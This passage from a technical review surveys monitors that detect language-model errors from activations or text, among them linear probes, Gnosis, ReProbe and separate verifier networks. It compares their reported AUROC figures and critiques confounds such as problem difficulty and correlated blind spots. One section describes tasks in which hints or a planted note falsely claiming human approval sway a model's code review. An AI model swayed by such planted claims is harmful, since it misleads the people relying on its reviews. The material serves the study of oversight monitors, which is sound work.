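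In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes trained on one data set also work on others. According to Li and colleagues, the probes generalized only slightly better than a baseline that used the output logits. Orgad and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question, used them to define types of error, and showed that probes could predict the type.

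Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a linear probe to detect wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems. The score is again $s = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$, but $h$ now holds the activations of one layer at the last token of the complete solution. Training took five steps:

1. The base model solved 100 problems, always writing its most probable next token.
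2. A program compared each final answer with the reference and set the error label $e$ to 1 if it was wrong.
3. The base model processed each problem and solution again, and Yuan and colleagues saved the last token's activations at every candidate layer.
4. For each layer, they rescaled every activation to mean 0 and variance 1, fitted $w$ and $b$, and measured the AUROC by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the problems and testing on the rest, five times over.
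5. They kept the layer with the highest AUROC and fitted the probe again on all 100 problems.

The loss was cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[e_i\log s_i + (1-e_i)\log(1-s_i)\bigr] + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad C = 0.1.$$

The penalty matters because a layer has thousands of activations and there were only 100 examples. Without it, a linear probe could fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones.

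| Base model | Accuracy | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The paper's headline AUROC of 0.95 comes from Qwen2.5-3B, which did much better than the other models on new problems. In a smaller test of the same model, with 89 solutions, the last-token probe reached only 0.80. Cross-validation on 100 problems is also unreliable, as the drop for the 1.5B model shows. This is partly because Yuan and colleagues used the cross-validation score to choose the layer, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

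The probe still beat simpler signals on Qwen2.5-3B. The probability of the generated text had an AUROC of 0.68, the model's stated confidence 0.67, and agreement among five sampled solutions 0.82. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found that probes also detect correctness in six diffusion models for code, which produce text by removing noise instead of writing from left to right. However, these probes had no consistent advantage over the models' own confidence.

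### Gnosis

A probe on the last token misses anything the base model computed at other positions that didn't reach that token. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) introduced Gnosis, a two-input monitor that reads the whole prompt and answer.

The first is the last layer's activations at every token. With $S$ tokens and $D$ activations per token, these form an $S \times D$ table $H$.

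The second is a set of attention maps. In an attention layer, each token collects information from earlier tokens, and the map records how much weight the token gives to each of them. Every layer has several parallel attention heads, each with its own $S \times S$ map.

These inputs are very large. For 12,000 tokens, a single attention map has 144 million entries. Gnosis therefore shrinks both inputs to a fixed size by averaging neighbouring entries:

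$$H \in \mathbb{R}^{S\times D} \;\to\; \tilde H \in \mathbb{R}^{192\times D}, \qquad A_{\ell,h} \in \mathbb{R}^{S\times S} \;\to\; \tilde A_{\ell,h} \in \mathbb{R}^{256\times 256}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ is the head. In a 12,000-token sequence, each of the 192 positions covers about 60 tokens, so the activations for a single wrong digit are averaged with those of the text around it. Gnosis uses the maps from only one layer in five, which worked as well as using the maps from every layer.

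An encoder then condenses each input into a short list of numbers. The encoder for the activations first applies convolutions, which combine each position with others at several distances. Attention blocks then combine information across all positions, and a pooling step with learned weights produces the summary $z_{\text{hid}}$.

The encoder for the attention maps treats each map as a small image. A convolutional network extracts features from it, and a fixed set of formulas adds statistics, such as how spread out the attention is and how much of it stays near the diagonal, where tokens attend to their close neighbours. Gnosis arranges the results in a grid by layer and head, combines them along rows and columns, and pools them into $z_{\text{attn}}$. A small network turns both summaries into the probability that the answer is correct:

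$$\hat p = \sigma\bigl(\mathrm{MLP}([z_{\text{hid}};\,z_{\text{attn}}])\bigr).$$

The alarm score is $1-\hat p$. Training changes only Gnosis's roughly 5 million weights and leaves the base model frozen, so the design meets the independence constraint.

Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate Gnosis for each base model. The model answered about 14,000 mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once, and a program compared the answers with the answer key. For the largest base model, generating the answers and training Gnosis took about 12 hours on two GPUs and cost about $25.

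The AUROC was measured on new questions from American mathematics competitions, TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions), and MMLU-Pro (academic questions in 14 fields, which were not part of the training data).

| Base model | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 4B-Thinking | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
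| Qwen3 8B | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

These figures exclude replies without a valid final answer, which made up 36% of the mathematics replies for Qwen3 8B. These replies are easy to spot without a monitor.

On Qwen3 1.7B, Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with a small neural probe on the final answer token, the entropy of the base model's token probabilities, and two reward models. The reward models were separate language models of 8 billion weights that others had trained to rate answers.

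| Monitor | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Skywork reward model, Qwen3-based | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Skywork reward model, Llama-based | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Token entropy | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Gnosis beat the simple probe by 9 to 16 points. Part of that gain probably comes from how it combines information across positions. In a separate test that used only activations, Gnosis's encoder had an AUROC of 0.92, while averaging the activations over all positions and feeding them to a small network gave 0.82.

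Adding the attention maps to the activations helped on some tasks but not others. On mathematics, activations alone and attention alone each reached 0.92, and the two together reached 0.95. On TriviaQA, activations alone reached 0.87, the same as both together, and attention alone reached 0.78.

Ghasemabadi and Niu also had Google's large language model Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the answers without an answer key. Gemini had a higher AUROC than Gnosis on gpt-oss-20b's mathematics answers (0.92 against 0.85) and MMLU-Pro answers (0.78 against 0.75), and on Qwen3 1.7B's trivia answers (0.90 against 0.87). On trivia answers from the other three base models it graded, Gemini's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 lower than Gnosis's.

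The mathematics results for gpt-oss-20b need some caution because Gemini and Gnosis may not have graded the same set of answers. About 45% of the answers were wrong, and at that error rate an AUROC of 0.92 would normally go with an AUPR-Error above 0.75. The paper reports an AUPR-Error of 0.86 for Gnosis but only 0.64 for Gemini.

Gnosis is much faster than the Qwen3-based reward model, which has to process the whole text. Gnosis took about 25 milliseconds per answer at length limits of both 12,000 and 24,000 tokens, while the reward model took 930 and 2,465 milliseconds, respectively.

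Gnosis can also score an unfinished answer, although it was trained only on complete ones. After 40% of a mathematics solution, it performed as well as the simple probe and the reward model did on the full solution. A system that stops bad solutions early would have to check at fixed intervals, because nobody knows when a solution is 40% complete. A Gnosis monitor trained on Qwen3 1.7B also worked on larger Qwen3 models with only a small loss in AUROC.

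### Finding the faulty step

A monitor for whole answers can warn that a long solution is wrong, but a reviewer still has to find the mistake. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor that scores every step while the base model writes. Some base models can follow an instruction to put each step on its own line, and for models that reason more freely, each sentence counts as a step.

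At every token, ReProbe reads the activations of all layers. A linear layer reduces them to a shorter list, and a transformer layer, the standard building block of language models, combines information across tokens. ReProbe then averages the results $h_\tau$ over the tokens $\tau$ of step $r_t$,

$$h_r = \frac{1}{|r_t|}\sum_{\tau\in r_t} h_\tau,$$

and a two-layer network turns the average into a score. The whole monitor has fewer than 10 million weights, and the base model stays frozen.

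The base model wrote three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems, and a grader marked every step as correct or incorrect to produce the training labels. The grader was either the base model itself or DeepSeek-R1, a larger language model. A model can grade its own steps better than it can solve the problem because it sees the correct answer when grading. On Qwen3-8B, the self-graded labels gave a slightly better monitor than DeepSeek-R1's labels.

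Ni and colleagues compared ReProbe with process reward models, which are separate language models trained to rate reasoning steps from the text. The results below are AUPR-Error over steps for ReProbe and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the strongest process reward models. "Other tasks" are planning trips, meetings and calendars, and answering general and scientific questions. None of these tasks were in ReProbe's training data.

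| Base model | Mathematics, ReProbe | Mathematics, reward model | Other tasks, ReProbe | Other tasks, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

ReProbe performed about as well as a model some 750 times its size, except on mathematics problems with the largest base model. AUPR-Error rises with the error rate, so the higher values for Qwen3-8B outside mathematics don't mean that errors were easier to detect there. About 59% of its steps in meeting planning were wrong, compared with about 15% on one of the mathematics sets.

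A linear probe that scored each token separately did much worse, with an AUPR-Error 0.12 lower on average for Qwen3-8B. ReProbe performed slightly worse on longer solutions. Its labels contain errors, since DeepSeek-R1 agreed with human judgments on 95% of steps in one mathematics set and about 90% elsewhere.

A second version of ReProbe reads attention weights and logits instead of activations. It took about 32 GPU-hours to train, compared with 4 for the activation version, because extracting attention maps rules out the fastest ways of computing attention. Gnosis also needs attention maps, so its 25 milliseconds may not include all the extra time needed to run it.

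#### When a solution can no longer recover

An invalid step does not always ruin the solution, because the base model may correct the mistake. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step after which the base model almost never recovers. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems.

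At regular points in a wrong solution, they had the base model write 4 to 16 new continuations and recorded the share $\hat p_t$ that reached the right answer. The best value still to come is

$$V_t^* = \max_{t'\geq t}\hat p_{t'},$$

and the failing step is the first $t$ at which $V_t^* \leq 0.1$. Suppose the shares at steps 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are 0.5, 0, 0.375, 0 and 0. The values of $V_t^*$ are then 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0 and 0, so the failing step is step 6. Step 2 doesn't count, even though all its continuations failed, because the solution was recoverable again at step 4.

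This sorts wrong solutions into three groups: those to problems that were beyond the model from the start, those that fail partway, and near misses that the model could still have corrected at the end.

Subhnil and colleagues first trained an ordinary monitor to predict whether the final answer was right. It read two layers and had an AUROC of 0.81 for both base models. When set to raise an alarm if the predicted chance of a correct answer fell below 50%, the monitor for the 8B model missed 47% of the near misses, 81% of the solutions that failed partway and 80% of the problems beyond the model's ability. This may be because the monitor partly measures how settled the base model is on its answer. The model may be just as settled when nearly every continuation ends in a wrong answer as when it is right.

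A second monitor read the same activations, but its training labels for wrong solutions were the shares $\hat p_t$. It gave higher alarm scores to solutions that failed partway than to near misses, the reverse of the first monitor. The two monitors also differed in other training settings, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal, but a monitor reading these activations can clearly produce either order.

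Finding the failing step proved much harder than detecting a wrong answer. Subhnil and colleagues compared their monitors with a rule that uses only the length of the solution. For a solution with $L$ steps, it predicts

$$t = \mathrm{round}\bigl(f\,(L-1)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is a fixed fraction fitted on other problems. With $f = 0.75$ and 25 steps, it always picks step 18. The rule works fairly well because solutions tend to fail late.

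On the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the failing step in 46.9% of cases. A monitor trained on the failing steps themselves, with the complete solution as input, did so in 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such monitors beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training settings. On the 8B model, the only monitor tested reached 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

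The activations may still contain the information. The labels are noisy, since eight independent continuations from a point where the model succeeds 20% of the time will all fail about one time in six. The stored activations were also imperfect, because for about half of the solutions, those saved for the final step came from a token in an earlier step.

ReProbe's better results do not contradict this. Its labels record whether each step is valid, but its AUPR-Error pools steps from many solutions. If one ten-step solution is flawless and another has eight wrong steps, a monitor that gives every step of the first the same low score and every step of the second the same high score catches all eight errors with 80% precision, even though it doesn't distinguish the wrong steps from the two correct ones beside them. Ni and colleagues' baselines did not include a rule based on a step's position,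 so it's unclear how much of ReProbe's performance comes from locating wrong steps and how much from recognizing bad solutions.

### Error or difficulty?

The same doubt applies to monitors of whole answers. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with 90% of the answers right, and half are hard, with 30% right. A monitor that only detects hard questions, without using the answer, has an AUROC of 0.81. It can help decide which questions need a reviewer, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

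Several of the results above may partly reflect how hard the problems are. Yuan and colleagues found that a probe on the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.79, nearly as high as the 0.80 on the full solution in the same test. A classifier that read only the text of the first step reached 0.59. They conclude that the model conceals what it knows about its errors. But the activations at that step also carry information about the problem, which the text classifier never saw, so the gap may come largely from the probe recognizing hard problems. Gnosis's success on unfinished solutions may have the same explanation, especially since its mathematics test mixes competitions of different difficulty.

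#### Comparing answers to the same question

The most direct way to control for a question's difficulty and topic is to sample several answers to it from the base model and compare the monitor's scores for the right and wrong ones.

Yuan and colleagues compared probe scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem, using five solutions to each of 50 problems. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions and could be used. On four models, the wrong solutions got higher scores on average, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.69. For Qwen2.5-3B it would be about 0.65, far below the 0.956 across different problems. On the DeepSeek model, the wrong solutions got slightly lower scores, but with only 14 usable problems the difference could be chance. The probes may therefore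 detect errors in individual solutions, but much of their AUROC seems to come from differences between problems.

#### Adding the monitor to a strong baseline

Another control is to train a baseline on everything available without the activations, then measure how much the activations add. Li and colleagues built such a baseline from the question, the answer's text, length, and format, the token probabilities, and the agreement among repeated answers. The table shows how much the AUROC rose when they added a linear probe's score.

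| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling catalogue numbers | +0.002 | +0.004 |
| Multiple-choice questions on security | +0.029 | +0.060 |

The probe alone detected invented catalogue numbers better than wrong multiple-choice answers, but adding it to the baseline helped much less with the catalogue numbers. For Qwen, a classifier given only the numbers in the response already had an AUROC of 0.98. The same numbers could appear in the training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones do not exist. When Li and colleagues also gave the baseline the full text of the multiple-choice responses, the gain from adding the probe fell from 0.060 to 0.039 for Llama.

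*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. A baseline using token probabilities and features of the question had an AUROC of 0.681, about the same as the activations alone (0.683). Adding the activations to the baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05, a result classed as unresolved under the study's plan, which was fixed in advance. The small gain shows that difficulty predicts much of what the probe predicts, but it doesn't show how much of the information in the activations is about difficulty.

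#### Length and format

Wrong solutions are often longer than right ones, and a monitor can detect length without receiving it as an input. Gnosis probably can, because it shrinks every attention map to the same size. If a token attends to its 50 nearest neighbours, they fill about 13 cells in the map of a 1,000-token text but only one in the map of a 12,000-token text. Ghasemabadi and Niu did not compare Gnosis with a baseline that uses only length or difficulty.

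Subhnil and colleagues did make such comparisons for their final-answer monitor. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checks its work, had an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, compared with 0.81 for the monitor. When they used a regression to remove the part of the monitor's score that was predictable from solution length, problem difficulty and three other variables, its AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72, still well above chance.

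This adjustment can remove evidence of errors, since a solution may be long because the base model made a mistake and kept trying to repair it. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty but not length, since a wrong answer can still be longer than a right one. A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question that are similar in length.

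## Reading the model itself or using a separate network

If a monitor does little better than a classifier that reads only the text, it may not need the base model's activations. Developers could instead train a separate network to detect errors from the question and the answer.

The activations the base model computes while answering may hold information that never reaches the text, such as how close another answer came to being chosen. But a monitor that reads them depends on how the base model represents the question. If the base model represents the wrong one of two people who share a name, its activations may describe that person as clearly as they would have described the right one. A separate network processes the text with its own weights, so it may not make the same mistake.

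A linear probe adds almost no computation to a pass that the base model makes anyway, while a separate network has to process the whole text itself. But a separate network does not need access to the base model's activations, which can shift with every update. Both designs can meet all four requirements of the independence constraint.

Results for the two designs are hard to compare because they often come from different tests. In *Mycelium*, a review of methods for detecting false statements by language models, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only if the labels, units of text and metrics are similar enough. The most useful experiments therefore keep the questions and labels fixed and change only what the monitor reads.

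### Original activations and replays

Oldfield and colleagues measured how much a monitor gains from using the activations that produced the original answer instead of those the same model computes when it rereads the exchange in another form.

In their first task, the base model read a forum post whose author asked whether they had behaved badly, and answered A for yes or B for no. The prompt also contained a hint, such as the user's opinion that the author was in the wrong. Let $q$ be the model's answer with the hint, $q_c$ its answer without the hint, and $q^*$ the answer that the hint suggests. The label is

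$$y = \mathbf{1}\{q_c \neq q^* \text{ and } q = q^*\}.$$

Oldfield and colleagues kept only the exchanges in which the model gave the hinted answer. The monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the answer or the model would have given it anyway.

In the second task, the base model reviewed a proposed change to a computer program and accepted or rejected it. Its input contained a planted note claiming that a human had already approved the change. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have rejected the change without this note.

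These labels record changed answers rather than factual errors. The forum had blamed the poster in every post used. Oldfield and colleagues tried hints in both directions, so a hint could move the model towards the forum's verdict or away from it.

The monitors were adapters that switched on only after the exchange had ended. A follow-up question then asked whether the answer would have been different without the hint, and the adapted model's probability of "yes" served as the score. Oldfield and colleagues trained a separate monitor on each of four versions of the exchange:

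- the original;
- a paraphrase, with the prompt reworded by another language model;
- a serialised version, with the same words packed into a single user message;
- a system-prompted version, with the original words and format after a note explaining that this was a replay.

All four monitors had to predict the label of the original run. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with the original than with each alternative. The last column is for the answer margin, which needs no trained monitor. The margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run.

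| Task and base model | AUROC, original | Gain over paraphrase | Gain over serialised | Gain over system-prompted | Gain over answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts, Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.084 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| Forum posts, Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.074 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Forum posts, Gemma-4-12B | 0.98 | 0.067 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.043 |
| Forum posts, Gemma-4-31B | 0.97 | 0.102 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
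| Program changes, Qwen3-14B | 0.94 | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.385 |
| Program changes, Gemma-4-12B | 0.80 | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.009 | −0.024 |

The original beat all three replays in every row, but its lead over the best replay was only 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B on the forum posts, the 95% confidence intervals for the gains over the serialised and system-prompted versions include zero. The interval for the one case where the answer margin did better also includes zero. The intervals come from five runs that reshuffled the same data, so they may be too narrow.

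The paraphrase usually did worst, but its monitor had to predict the effect of a prompt without receiving the exact words. The other two replays keep the words and change only the context in which the model processes them, so they better test what the original activations add.

The unstable cases, where rewording the prompt changed the label, made up 13% to 17% of the test posts. On these, the monitor trained on the original had the highest average AUROC for all four models, often by a wider margin than on the other posts.

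Original activations also helped on Qwen3-14B when the monitor had to predict, before the model saw a hint, whether the hint would change the model's answer. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from traces that following a hint leaves in the activations.

Developers can get this benefit without saving the activations. Oldfield and colleagues recomputed them by running the exact recorded text through the model again under the same settings, and monitors trained on the recomputed activations were almost identical to those trained on live ones.

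### One model's errors from another's activations

All the replays still passed through the base model. To test whether the base model is needed, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict one model's errors from another model's activations. It used ordinary error labels from three factual question sets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two mathematics sets (MATH and GSM1K). The base models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

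To predict Llama's errors, for example, they trained one linear probe on Llama's activations and others on the other models' activations for the same questions. Every probe used only the activations from the last token of the question, before the base model wrote an answer.

Over all questions, a model's own activations had no clear advantage over another model's for predicting its errors. On the factual questions, a probe on Gemma's own activations beat the best probe on another model's activations by about 0.02 AUROC. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors, so they may simply represent questions better.

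This is partly because the models tended to fail on the same questions. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe that predicts Gemma's failures from Gemma's activations can therefore predict Llama's failures fairly well too.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The own-model probes did better on all three factual sets but not on the mathematics problems. When the test also included the larger Qwen3-32B, their lead was 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA and 0.015 to 0.025 on HotpotQA, and it was less consistent on Mintaka. The lead was near zero in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, which would make sense if each model retrieves different facts as it processes the question.

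This test probably overstates the practical advantage. On these questions the outside model is right exactly when the base model is wrong, so any sign of the outside model's own success misleads its probe and lowers the probe's AUROC. A deployed monitor would also receive the other 80% of the questions, and over the full set the advantage mostly disappears.

Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to its names and nouns, had the base model read only those, and trained a probe on the resulting activations. This probe kept 54% of the original probe's above-chance performance on Mintaka and about 75% on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH. It fell to chance on GSM1K, whose word problems involve everyday things such as savings accounts. On the other datasets, a probe could get much of its performance by recognizing obscure people or hard branches of mathematics, which a separate network can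 recognize from the text.

### Separate networks that read the text

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned whole language models as monitors for answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Given only the question, Llama3-70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has little special information about its own correctness. The evidence is weak, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a monitor that labelled every answer correct would have been about as accurate as either model.

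When the monitors could also read the answers, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly itself. A probe on the base model cannot have this advantage, because a stronger separate network may contain the right answer when the base model doesn't.

A separate network can also learn from several base models at once. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers and error labels from eight models, and compared it with copies trained on one model each. On Llama3.1-8B's answers, the shared monitor had an AUROC of 0.890, while the copy trained on that model alone had 0.857. On Gemma3-27B's answers, the figures were 0.865 and 0.811. The shared monitor transferred less well to new sets of questions. An ordinary probe cannot pool training data in this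 way because activation dimensions don't correspond across models. A separate network may therefore be the better choice when each base model has produced few errors.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared text with activations on language models' behaviour in response to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program that called a function with the numbers 10 and 2. It gave the range of the function's return values as 2 to 9, but the correct range was 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the function's inputs were named a and b instead of max and min.

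Karvonen and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict from the transcript whether such an edit would change Gemma's behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it could use one of three tools that describe Gemma's activations in words or as labelled features. With Gemini-3.1-Pro as the predictor, one tool lowered the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.654.

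Karvonen and colleagues found that the cause appeared explicitly in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. None of the tools had been trained on the outcomes of such edits, whereas a probe is trained on labels for its own task. The result is therefore stronger evidence against reading activations through a general-purpose description than against trained monitors.

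In a second experiment, closer to ordinary monitor training, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. They trained both predictors of a given model on the same examples. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite with written explanations. A model's explanation of its own answer helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This paper measured the usefulness of an explanation, while the other measured a yes-or-no prediction. Both concern behaviour under changed prompts, so neither directly shows which design detects more factual errors.

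### Shared blind spots

The two designs can be equally accurate but miss different errors. In that case, using both works better than using either alone, and the improvement is larger when their misses are less correlated.

Take the earlier example with 500 errors among 10,000 answers, and suppose that each of two monitors misses a share $p = 0.2$ of the errors. The system raises an alarm if either monitor does, so an error gets through only if both miss it. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two monitors' misses, the probability of this is

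$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) = 0.04 + 0.16\rho.$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Errors missed by both | Number out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60 |
| 1 (the same misses) | 20% | 100 |

With a correlation of 1, the second monitor catches nothing that the first doesn't.

The second monitor can also add false alarms. If each monitor flags 10% of the 9,500 correct answers, the combined system flags 19% of them when the false alarms are independent and 10% when they coincide. The ideal pair would miss different errors but raise false alarms on the same correct answers.

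Two monitors' misses can be correlated even if the monitors have nothing in common. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and both monitors catch them all, while the other half are subtle and each monitor independently misses 40% of them. Each monitor then misses 20% of all errors, and both miss 16% of the subtle ones, or 8% of all errors. If their misses were independent across all errors, both would miss only 4%.

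In software engineering, N-version programming relies on a similar assumption, that programs written independently will fail independently. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* by running 27 independently written versions of one program on a million test cases each. The software writer Ganssle quotes their conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

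*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later reported that the individual programs were extremely reliable, but that more than one program failed on the same input far more often than expected. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. The experiment shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independent errors, but Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem these programs solved, so it doesn't establish how strongly the errors of neural networks are correlated.

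Language models have more in common than those programs did, since many of them learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both miss a multiple-choice question. If they chose wrong options at random, they would match a third of the time on questions with four options. The paper found that models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so for accurate models and for models with the same developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a related measure that also accounts for agreement on correct answers and for the models' output probabilities.

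A more accurate monitor can still be the better choice, even if a larger share of its errors match the base model's, because it makes fewer errors overall. Suppose a weak monitor also fails 40% of the questions that the base model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in half of those cases. It then shares 20% of the base model's errors. A stronger monitor might fail only 20% of those questions but give the same wrong answer in 70% of those cases, so it would share 14% of the base model's errors.

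### Errors that the base model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that a monitor on the base model is most likely to miss. They had each model answer each factual question 16 times, once with its most probable answer and 15 times with some randomness. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the total as models improve.

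Methods that look for disagreement among repeated answers cannot detect self-consistent errors, where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. One such method had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A small neural probe on the base model's activations did better, though its AUROC also fell, from 0.86–0.96 on inconsistent errors to 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent ones. The activations behind self-consistent errors seem to resemble those behind correct answers more than the activations behind inconsistent errors do.

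Tan and colleagues then gave the base model's answer to a second language model, the verifier, and trained another probe on the verifier's activations. They combined the two probes' scores in a weighted average, choosing the weight on validation data. The results below are for self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions. The base model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on these errors.

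| Verifier | AUROC, verifier's probe alone | AUROC, both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

Used alone, the large verifiers beat the base model's own probe, probably in part because they have learned more science. The results for the small verifiers are more informative about blind spots. Alone, they were slightly worse than the probe, but combining their scores with the probe's helped, so they must have ranked some answers better than it did. The small Llama verifier helped more than the small Qwen one, which would make sense if models from the same family share more errors. The differences are small, though, and averaging two noisy scores may account for some of the gain.

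Tan and colleagues also found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The two models' errors could still be correlated. If Llama made such errors on 3% of all questions, for instance, 9.6% would be more than three times the overlap expected by chance. Even then, a verifier could help with the other 90%.

Running a verifier on every answer takes a lot of compute. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that comparing answers with a second model's helps even when the second model is weaker. It saves compute by running this verifier only when the base model's repeated answers agree moderately. This rule would skip the self-consistent errors, because the repeated answers to those questions agree completely. To catch them, a system would also have to send at least some of the most consistent answers to the verifier.

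### Choosing a monitor for the expected errors

A probe on the base model's own activations is a good choice when the model fails to recall a fact and its answers vary. Tan and colleagues' probes detected such errors well, and the results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the base model's activations contain some information about recall that another model's activations lack. The base model's activations also give a small advantage in detecting answers that a hint or planted instruction has changed.

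A probe can predict an error before the base model writes anything, whereas a text monitor can check an answer only after it is written. However, *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of seven language models with up to 7 billion weights, found a statistically significant early signal in only two. In every model above 410 million weights, output confidence detected false statements better than the probe, so developers should try this simpler score before they train either kind of monitor.

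The evidence for mathematics is mixed. A model's own activations gave no advantage when the probe read only the problem, but Gnosis, which reads the whole solution, beat two larger reward models that read the text. Researchers could train the same architecture on a second model's activations to test whether Gnosis did better because it reads the base model or because of how it combines its inputs.

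A separate network, preferably a larger one from a different developer, is most useful for catching factual errors that the base model repeats confidently. The evidence for this comes mainly from short answers to trivia and science questions. Developers who can run both designs should test them on the same held-out errors and count how many both miss, because two monitors with high recall may still miss the same errors.

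## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid

Developers have to choose a threshold before they can count the errors a monitor misses. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets more errors through, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Costs and limits

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs $c_M$ and an alarm on a correct answer costs $c_F$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being wrong, the expected cost is $p\,c_M$ for accepting it and $(1-p)\,c_F$ for raising an alarm. The alarm is cheaper when

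$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

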